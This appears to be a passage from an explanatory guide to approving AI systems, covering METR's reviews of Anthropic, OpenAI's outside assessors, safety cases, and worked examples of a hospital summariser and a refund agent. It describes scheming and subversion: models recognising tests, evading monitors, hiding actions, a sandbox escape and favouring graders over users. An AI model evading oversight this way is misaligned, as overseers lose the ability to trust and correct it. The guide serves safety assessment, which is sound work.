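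IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article, reports that the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said that the study had not properly explained the gap.

The same programmers' projects also provide an example of good judgement. METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of the tasks, and its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. The reviewers could see the code and knew what the project needed, whereas the programmers judging their own speed had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

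Most participants had used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% is a poor guide to tools in 2026. METR tried to update it, but by early 2026 many more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

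So METR's best current view on this question is itself a judgement, based partly on conversations with the participants. The original trial gives a reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed, but it doesn't show how to correct them, so a programmer who reports a 20% gain in 2026 may be overestimating it or may be right.

### A staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied on expert judgement in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used for this purpose, so the company surveyed 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4" at Anthropic).

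Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "less than 50%" and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, but had more serious objections to the survey's design. People who thought the chance was 45% and people who thought it was 0.1% would have had to choose the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not support the claim that the risk was very low. METR also cited its own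 trial as a reason to doubt that people can give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work.

The wording may have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only the alarming answers, so it could correct false alarms but not false reassurance. Contacting a random selection of all 16 respondents would have avoided this. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people it contacted hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

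METR suggested neutral wording, more respondents, a record of how long each had used the model, and either a "less than 1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. These changes would take very little effort. Anthropic could also have measured how accurate its staff's judgements were by first asking them to predict the results of tests it had already run.

In the executive summary of its original review, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody had reported the model automating an important field. Most of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR published the review on 8 May, and its conclusions did not cover Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but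 did not use it, and it removed nothing from the review.

### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR had much better access when it returned to Anthropic in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up AI development. Over about 11 weeks, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

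This number is easy to confuse with others that people published about the same company:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 12 times | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model and without AI |
| 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 and in 2021–2024 |
| 1.9 times | Growth in the models' benchmark scores since October 2025 and before it |
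| About 2 times | METR's judgement of the pace of improvement in October 2026 and in March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Less than 2 times | Anthropic's judgement, in August, of its research speed with AI and without it |

The first figure comes from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 2025 trial is a strong reason not to take it at face value. Even if it is right, models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

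The code figure has the same difficulty. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that each researcher's output had more than doubled, provided the code is as good as it used to be. He said that this was his own opinion, that colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. These disclosures let a reader judge how much weight to give the estimate.

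In September, Anthropic had published its own estimate of the speed-up in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which put it at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This estimate and METR's figure of 2 may measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't prove that Anthropic was too cautious. METR compares the present with the past, so its figure includes every cause of faster progress. A company that asks how much AI speeds up its research compares the present with what it could do now without AI.

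METR's estimate of total acceleration can be converted into an estimate of the speedup from AI alone. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that rise, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. This is consistent with the September estimate of at least 1.5 and with Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its speed. At the low end of METR's range, the estimates would conflict, because AI could not speed up research by a factor of 1.5 if the total acceleration were only 1.3.

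METR still thought Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration at the time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, so outsiders cannot easily check its criticism.

### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for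 going faster.

His second reason is serious, because METR was worried about this kind of acceleration. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, which METR itself describes as uncertain. Its team members disagreed, and its view of what might slow progress down changed several times as more data arrived. However, Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Reviewers are more convincing when the evidence changes their minds than when it confirms what they predicted.

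METR takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. It still needs a developer's permission to do a review like this one, which gives it a reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that this incentive did not stop it from reaching unwelcome conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. The terms differ, as Zvi sets out:

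| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
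| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong on removals. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Information from conversations with staff is harder to use, because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. If an employee describes a safety rule that everyone ignores, Apollo may therefore be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

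In September, Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Zvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that pledge, because the assessors have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. The researchers' dispute with the company is a reason for some caution, but the published terms support most of what they say.

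For a sign-off, the review's narrow scope matters more than the label "independent". A good report from Transluce would be evidence about the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but not about whether staff obey the rules for internal use. An approver should ask who chose the question, which requests the developer refused, and who had final approval over publication.

### Fixed thresholds or argued reports

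Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on fixed rules, under which the company would pause if a model reached a capability threshold and it could not provide the required safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gave much more weight to Risk Reports, in which the company periodically sets out its evidence and argues for a conclusion about the overall risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic also no longer pledges to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

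Anthropic argued that thresholds had proved harder to apply than it had hoped, because tests often didn't show clearly whether a model was above or below one. It also argued that a pause by one careful developer would achieve little if less careful ones carried on. Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR warned that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that causes alarm.

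Events over the rest of the year gave both sides some support. Version 3 kept a threshold for AI research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic became less confident that it was still below this threshold, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. On 5 November METR published its estimate of a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found two further statements from Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing for its stock market listing the next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from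 future models" and its overall rate of progress.

These statements can all be true, since one concerns a single model and another the company's direction. But applying a threshold that allows both answers within two days still requires judgement, as Anthropic said.

The argued reports have also been useful to outsiders. METR could find the missing survey answer because Anthropic had described the survey. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

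The critics' objection still stands, because even a careful and candid report can leave the company free to do what it had already planned. An approver can address this by accepting an argued report as the evidence and setting the consequences in advance, including what happens if the reviewers disagree or the report's conclusion is uncertain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants fixed consequences if they apply to everyone. On 30 November, according to WPXI, he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. No threshold required the delay, and Anthropic will judge whether its progress is enough to end the delay.

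## Combining the evidence into one decision

To decide whether to deploy the summariser, the approver has to know what claim each piece of evidence supports, and what else must be true for that claim to follow. The hospital has its own analysis, test results, the supplier's record and the opinions of its staff, but counting how many of these favour approval would be a poor way to decide. The test results mean little if the markers miss omissions in the summaries, and if the pharmacists formed their opinion by reading the test report, their agreement adds no further evidence.

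### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets this out in writing. As Lee and colleagues explain, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out because it often seems obvious. But to get from 6,000 tests without an omission to its claim about discharge summaries, the hospital needs at least four smaller claims:

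| Smaller claim | Evidence for it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser omits an allergy from at most 1 in 2,000 test notes | 6,000 tests without an omission | The rate is too high even on the test notes |
| The test notes resemble the wards' notes | A comparison with last year's notes, by ward and format | The rate on scanned charts could be far higher |
| The markers recognise omissions | The share of planted omissions that they found | The clean run may only show that the markers missed things |
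| The wards will use the version that the hospital tested | The supplier's contract and a version check | The evidence is about a different model |

The hospital needs all four to hold, so its doubts about each add up. If it is 95% confident in each and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 81% confident that all four hold. The 6,000 tests support only the first row, and running 60,000 would not strengthen the case for the other three.

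*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for putting evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A reader can accept that the tests took place and still be unable to check whether they support the claim.

The missing argument matters most when the evidence is a search that found nothing, such as a red team's failed attack. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this negative evidence and points out that trusting it requires arguments that the search was reliable. The safety case therefore needs another branch about the red team's skill and incentives.

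Some steps in a safety case are value judgements. If the hospital argues that two missed allergies in six months are tolerable, it is making what Lee and colleagues call a normative argument, which no test can settle. Writing it down as a separate step lets a patients' representative dispute it without disputing the statistics.

### Arguments that share an assumption

The hospital needs all four smaller claims to be true, so each one adds to its doubt. A second, separate argument for the same conclusion should reduce that doubt. Suppose the approver thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument from testing is unsound, and a 10% chance that the argument from the supplier's record is. If the two doubts are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are unsound is 1%.

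Lines of evidence are seldom unrelated. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a second line of evidence adds less when it shares an assumption with the first. At the hospital, both lines might rely on staff entering every allergy in the proper field of the patient record. If the markers and the doctors at the other hospitals check only that field, nobody will notice when the summariser leaves out an allergy that a nurse typed into the free text.

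Suppose the chance that this assumption is badly wrong is 5%, about half the doubt about each argument. The probability that both arguments are unsound is then about 5.3%, so the second argument roughly halves the doubt rather than cutting it by nine-tenths, as it seemed to. A third argument with the same weakness would reduce the doubt only to 5.0%. Checking the shared assumption would help the hospital much more. If it read a few hundred records and reduced its doubt about the assumption to 1%, the first two arguments would leave a doubt of about 1.3%.

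A single line of evidence can even become less convincing as it grows. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking that the summariser is equally likely to omit an allergy once in 1,000 summaries or once in 100,000. It also sees a 5% chance that its marking software has a fault that hides every omission. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results if no test shows an omission:

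| Clean tests | Chance that the marking is faulty | Chance that the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 11% |
| 1 million | Over 99% | 50% |

We would expect even the better summariser to omit about ten allergies in a million summaries. If the tests find none, the marking software is probably failing to detect omissions, in which case the results tell us nothing about the summariser. Giving the software a summary with an allergy deliberately left out would expose this fault on the first day.

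### The four claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI has the same structure but addresses a much harder question than missing allergies. Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims confidently to continue developing frontier models safely. A team of six will examine these claims over four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

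| Claim | Main kind of evidence | How it could look true when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Engineering analysis of the training record | Reviewers miss the examples that mattered |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it | Limited testing | The model recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Operating experience | Monitors miss the attempts |
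| Reasoning behind it would be detectable | Tests of the monitors and of how openly the model reasons | The monitors catch the cases testers thought of and miss others |

Expert judgement has no row, but Apollo will need it throughout, for example to decide whether an evaluation was strong.

These four reasons for confidence are not independent, because two of them depend heavily on the claim that a model can't plan subversion without revealing it. If it can, it may pass the evaluations and also leave a clean record in deployment.

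OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. One reason for caution is that a pilot review by METR and Redwood found a vulnerability that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

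The claim about training depends less on the model's openness, because reviewers can check which actions earned a high score whether or not the model explained them. Apollo has some reason to check carefully. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for. This isn't subversion, but such a model would have a motive to get round a control if graders ever rewarded doing so.

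According to the terms Zvi quotes, the first stage of the pilot will give Apollo selected models and versions saved during training, relevant training data, records of changes to the training, evaluation results, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

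Outside testers have usually had much less to work with. Until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In earlier Apollo work, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer might argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

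The claim about internal use is absolute, so one confirmed attempt would refute it. Whether the July escape from a sandbox counts as one depends on how Apollo separates subverting a control from cheating on a test. A developer that has found an attempt needs a weaker claim, perhaps that attempts are rare and that the permission system stops them from doing damage. OpenAI would have to support that claim with different evidence.

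Apollo's access will limit how much of this it can settle. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If Apollo has to work the same way, its conclusions about internal use will depend on what its AI agents detect as well as on OpenAI's monitors.

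Anyone approving an OpenAI model before mid-March 2027, four months after the announcement, can use the list of claims but probably not the full findings. It's also unclear how much the findings will affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this kind of work may achieve little if it carries little weight in a developer's decisions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up assessment in early 2027 in which, according to Zvi, Transluce would learn how evaluation results inform release decisions.

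### Putting analysis and a clean run into one number

Sometimes engineers have good reason to think that a failure cannot occur. Suppose a shop's payment system is meant to reject any refund to a card other than the one used to pay for the order. Engineers read the code and found no way round the rule. Testers then made 10,000 varied attempts to get round it, and none succeeded. An approver would like to combine the two results.

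The ordinary Bayesian method requires the approver to say how likely every possible failure rate is if the engineers are wrong, and nobody knows that. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an approach that asks for much less, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The approver states only a confidence *θ* that the failure cannot occur, and the method assumes the worst about everything else:

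1. With probability *θ*, the failure rate is zero and a clean run is certain.
2. With probability 1 − *θ*, the failure rate is some *p* above zero, and *n* tests will all be clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the expected failure rate:

> (1 − *θ*)*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

4. Since nobody knows *p*, the approver uses the value that makes this expression largest.

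The worst value of *p* is a little above 1/*n*, because a much higher *p* would almost certainly have caused a failure in the tests and a much lower one would cause few failures in use. With *θ* at 90% and 10,000 tests, the worst value is about 1 in 9,600. Spreading the doubt over several failure rates cannot give a worse answer than putting it all on this one.

| Confidence that the failure cannot occur (*θ*) | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
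|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 280 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 39 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.037 |

The figures are the highest expected number of failures per million uses. For 10,000 tests, the figure is about 4 at 90% confidence and 30 at 50%. These are expected rates, so they aren't directly comparable with a 95% upper bound, which would be 300 per million for the same tests.

The table also shows how much the answer depends on *θ*, which is a judgement. Raising *θ* from 90% to 99% has slightly more effect than increasing the number of tests from 10,000 to 100,000. The approver should therefore ask how the engineers chose the figure. If they have declared 40 similar controls unbreakable and three of those later failed, they can defend 90% but not 99%.

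The formula also assumes that the tests could reveal whatever the engineers missed. If the engineers and the testers both worked from a specification that omits gift cards, 10,000 attempts with ordinary cards will not test refunds to gift cards.

Conservative Bayesian inference suits payment rules and permissions much better than it suits a language model's behaviour. Nobody can credibly claim that a summariser will never omit an allergy, so *θ* would be close to zero. At exactly zero the method gives no useful limit, because it allows for an approver who was already so certain of some high failure rate that no evidence could change their mind. For claims about a model's behaviour, the approver has to rely on the upper bound from the tests and on the operating record.

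### A refund agent: an invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. An online shop wants to replace the model in its AI agent, which can grant refunds and handles 400,000 conversations a month. The shop claims that with the new model, at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, or 40 a month, will end in a wrongful refund.

The old model handled 4.8 million conversations in the past year, and staff found 240 wrongful refunds. The shop planted known cases and learned that its reviewers find about 60% of them, so the true total was about 400, or 1 in 12,000 conversations. The old model meets the claim, but only by a small margin. If reviewers caught only half of the wrongful refunds, the estimated rate would be 1 in 10,000.

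The shop then replays 12,000 of last year's conversations with the new model, and experienced staff check every decision closely enough to miss almost nothing. They find no wrongful refunds, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 in 4,000 conversations, or 100 wrongful refunds a month. This is useful evidence against a serious new fault, because a model that made a mistake once in 2,000 conversations would have had only a 0.25% chance of a clean replay. But the replay barely distinguishes a model exactly as good as the old one, which would have had a 37% chance, from one that just missed the claim, which would have had nearly the same chance.

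The shop can use only part of the old model's record to make up the difference. According to the shop's engineer, the refund policy, the payment tool and the agent's instructions are the same, and only the model is new. But most of the 240 refunds happened because the old model believed a customer's false story, and the record doesn't show how readily the new model will believe such stories. The shop therefore can't count the 4.8 million conversations as trials of the new model. It can reuse the 60% detection rate, since the same reviewers will do the same checks.

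The old record and the replay both consist of what customers said to the old agent, so relying on them also assumes that customers will talk to the new one the same way. If the new agent gives in when someone asks a fifth time, customers will find out and tell each other. Neither source contains an example of this, so the shop needs some live experience with the new agent.

Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The replay supplied 12,000, which leaves 18,000. If the new model handles a random 5% of traffic, it will have 20,000 conversations a month, which count as 12,000 trials at 60% detection. The shop needs 45 days to collect the rest. A stricter approver might ask for all 30,000 trials to come from live traffic, which would take 75 days.

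| True rate of wrongful refunds | Chance that staff find none in the 45 days |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 12,000 (the old model's rate) | 22% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 74% |

The old model meets the claim, but a new model that is exactly as good would have only a 22% chance of getting through the trial without a detected mistake. The chance is this low because the claim is so close to the old model's performance. The shop would need about 2.1 million effective trials, or nearly nine months of all its traffic, to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a mistake rate of 1 in 12,000 is better than 1 in 10,000.

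The shop could consider whether it needs 1 in 10,000. A claim of 1 in 5,000 would need only 3,000 more effective trials, which would take about eight days, and a model as good as the old one would pass 78% of the time. If a wrongful refund costs $60 on average, the looser claim would allow another $2,400 of losses a month. The shop should choose before the trial, because switching to the looser claim after a disappointing result would look like an excuse.

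A trial is safe to run because the payment system, which is outside the model, stops the agent from paying out more than $1,000 a day. After that, staff decide on refunds. Even if every refund the agent granted were wrongful, the shop would lose at most $45,000 in 45 days. It will probably lose far less. At the replay's upper bound of 1 in 4,000, the 30,000 live conversations would include seven or eight wrongful refunds, totalling about $450. Once the agent reaches the cap, it can no longer grant a wrongful refund, so later conversations that day don't count towards the 18,000. A cap that takes effect every afternoon would therefore lengthen the trial.

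The approver therefore signs a narrower statement than the shop first had in mind: the new model may handle a random 5% of refund conversations for 45 days, with the daily cap in place. The approval depends on the cap, which engineers have read in the code and tried to exceed, and on the shop's willingness to risk $45,000, not on the unknown failure rate. If the detection rate is 40%, the trial will need about 68 days instead of 45, but the maximum daily loss will stay the same. The approver does not sign the claim of 1 in 10,000. A full launch would also need a different limit, because scaling the cap to all traffic would allow losses of $20,000 a day, or $600,000 a month.

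The shop's claim doesn't cover customers who were owed a refund and didn't get it, and none of this evidence would reveal that gap. A model that refused every refund would pass the trial perfectly. The shop needs a second claim, with its own tests, to cover these customers.

### Objections to safety cases

The shop's employees want the new model and also write the case for it, so they may stop looking for evidence once they have enough to convince the approver. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

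One response is to have someone argue the other side. AISI recommends searching for "countercases", and in the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, arguing for the opposite conclusion helped the reviewers challenge the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Feakins and colleagues are warier of a related idea, the "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. They note that industry authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the method's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason to be careful with formal risk cases, but asking a capable colleague to spend a week attacking the safety argument still seems worthwhile.

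Apollo's design offers another protection because it is meant to test claims written down in advance. The shop can do the same by recording, before the trial, how many wrongful refunds would disprove the claim. Neither measure helps much if the person who wants the launch also chooses the critic and decides when the criticism has been answered.

Critics also worry about false precision. A figure such as "4 in a million" looks like a measurement, even when half of it came from an engineer's intuition about some code. Diagrams of claims and evidence can give the same false impression without any numbers. AISI itself was unsure how much structure is appropriate, and expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, however neat the structure.

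The best way to handle doubtful inputs is to vary them and see whether the decision changes. Leaving them out would not remove the uncertainty. When *θ* falls from 90% to 50%, the expected failure rate rises sevenfold, so anyone whose decision depends on that difference isn't ready to decide. In the refund example, lowering the detection rate from 60% to 40% would put the old model's rate at 1 in 8,000, above the limit the shop set for the new one, but would not change the maximum daily loss in the trial. An approver can learn from this which numbers need more work.

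Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, make a more fundamental criticism. AI researchers justify adopting safety cases by pointing to their success in industries such as nuclear power, which formally introduced them in Britain in 1965. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Most published versions for AI start with a finished model and argue that it's safe to deploy because testers found nothing seriously wrong. The York researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. If AI developers adopt safety cases without these methods, the record of other industries no longer supports doing so. The result may be "paper safety", a document that only gives formal approval to a decision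 somebody has already made.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues, whose work on open problems in AI safety cases implied that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse may be true, since people who work with a powerful and opaque model have a greater need for a careful organisation around them. The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support, because it happened inside the developer's own testing, where staff procedures and network settings mattered as much as the model.

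Developers have moved some way towards what the York researchers want. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before external release. During training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Later it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. Apollo's claim about incentives directly concerns training decisions. It is less clear how rigorous OpenAI's safety cases are. The Indian Express reported that in September the company still called them an "aspirational north star".

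The comparison with aircraft engines is limited because, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A record of their decisions is therefore weaker evidence than an engine maker's would be, and approval has to rely more on tests and operating experience.

A buyer such as the shop may never see the developer's record, but it can record its own decisions about permissions, instructions and caps, and ask the supplier for the rest.

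Bowen and colleagues, according to Feakins and colleagues, believe that a safety case lets a developer stop looking for problems. They read a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard as saying that evaluators need only confirm one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues question this reading, since the ministry keeps re-evaluating equipment until it goes out of service. But they accept that the danger is real, and cite a 2008 complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens after approval. Lee and colleagues propose software that would update the safety case after each round of design or testing and keep earlier versions for auditors. This could keep the safety case current, but someone still has to read it and decide whether the approval should stand.

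## Approving with conditions, reviewing and withdrawing approval

After reading the safety case, the hospital could approve its summariser as proposed, approve it for fewer uses, run a trial, postpone the decision or refuse approval. The right choice depends on which evidence is missing and whether anyone can get it.

### Five possible decisions

Full approval needs support for every smaller claim the main claim depends on, with the margin the approver chose before seeing the results. If the support covers only some cases, the approver can approve those. For example, if the hospital has good results for typed notes but none for the ward that scans handwritten charts, it can leave that ward out. The software should enforce the limit, because staff probably won't follow a notice about not uploading scanned charts when they are busy.

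In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products for different uses. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A trial is suitable when nobody knows the failure rate but the worst possible loss is tolerable, as with the refund agent and its daily cap. The nuclear rule similarly allowed plants that received operating licences between February 1983 and November 1985 to run before they had finished qualifying their equipment, if an analysis showed that this was safe. According to the eCFR, the analysis had to consider, where appropriate, whether other equipment could do the same job, whether partial test data were valid, and whether a failure would mislead the operator.

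The question about misleading the operator is worth asking about the summariser. If the software crashes, the doctor writes the summary by hand, but if it leaves out an allergy, the doctor receives a document that looks complete. A trial therefore needs more protection against omissions than against crashes. For example, a pharmacist could check every summary.

Postponing makes sense when somebody can supply the missing evidence or safeguard within a reasonable time. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. An approver who postpones should write down what is missing and when to decide again, because otherwise the model may eventually be released because people are tired of waiting.

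An approver should refuse when the evidence contradicts the claim and no available condition would make the use tolerable. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was close to such a case. An approver should also refuse if no obtainable evidence could support the claim, for example that an agent with no hard limits on what it can do has a failure rate of one in a billion. The refusal applies to that claim, and the same model may be acceptable for a more modest use.

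### The approval file

The nuclear rule requires plant operators to keep the qualification file current and auditable for as long as the equipment is in the plant or in storage for future use. Anyone who opens it should be able to verify that the item is qualified for its application and will perform as specified until the end of its qualified life. An approval file for an AI system can do the same job:

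| Entry | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 omits a recorded drug allergy from at most 1 in 1,000 discharge summaries |
| Evidence | 8,000 tests with no omission found; markers caught 400 of 500 planted omissions, so the tests count as at least 6,000 |
| Assumptions | Staff enter allergies in the proper field; ward doctors notice nine omissions in ten |
| Conditions | Typed notes only; read-only access; a pharmacist checks every summary for two months |
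| Dissent | A senior nurse expects doctors to read less carefully as they come to trust the summaries |
| Signatory | The medical director, who can also suspend use |
| Expiry | Six months, 20,000 summaries or a change of model, whichever comes first |

The hospital can check the nurse's objection with an audit after three months. If the audit finds that doctors notice only half of the omissions, ten of the 20 that the claim permits would get past them, instead of two. Without the entry, people might remember the decision as unanimous and never order the audit.

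It is safer for access to the summariser to end on the expiry date unless the medical director signs again. If it keeps running until somebody objects, the approval will probably last longer than the evidence supports. The pharmacist's two months of checks can provide much of the evidence for renewal, since a clean result would be about as strong as the original tests and would come from real notes.

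OpenAI follows part of this pattern. Its Frontier Governance Framework says the company documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update each model's risk report.

One reason OpenAI accepts for skipping an update is that it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This reason is questionable because a planned release is not evidence about the model people are already using, and the plan may fall through, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

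### What reopens an approval

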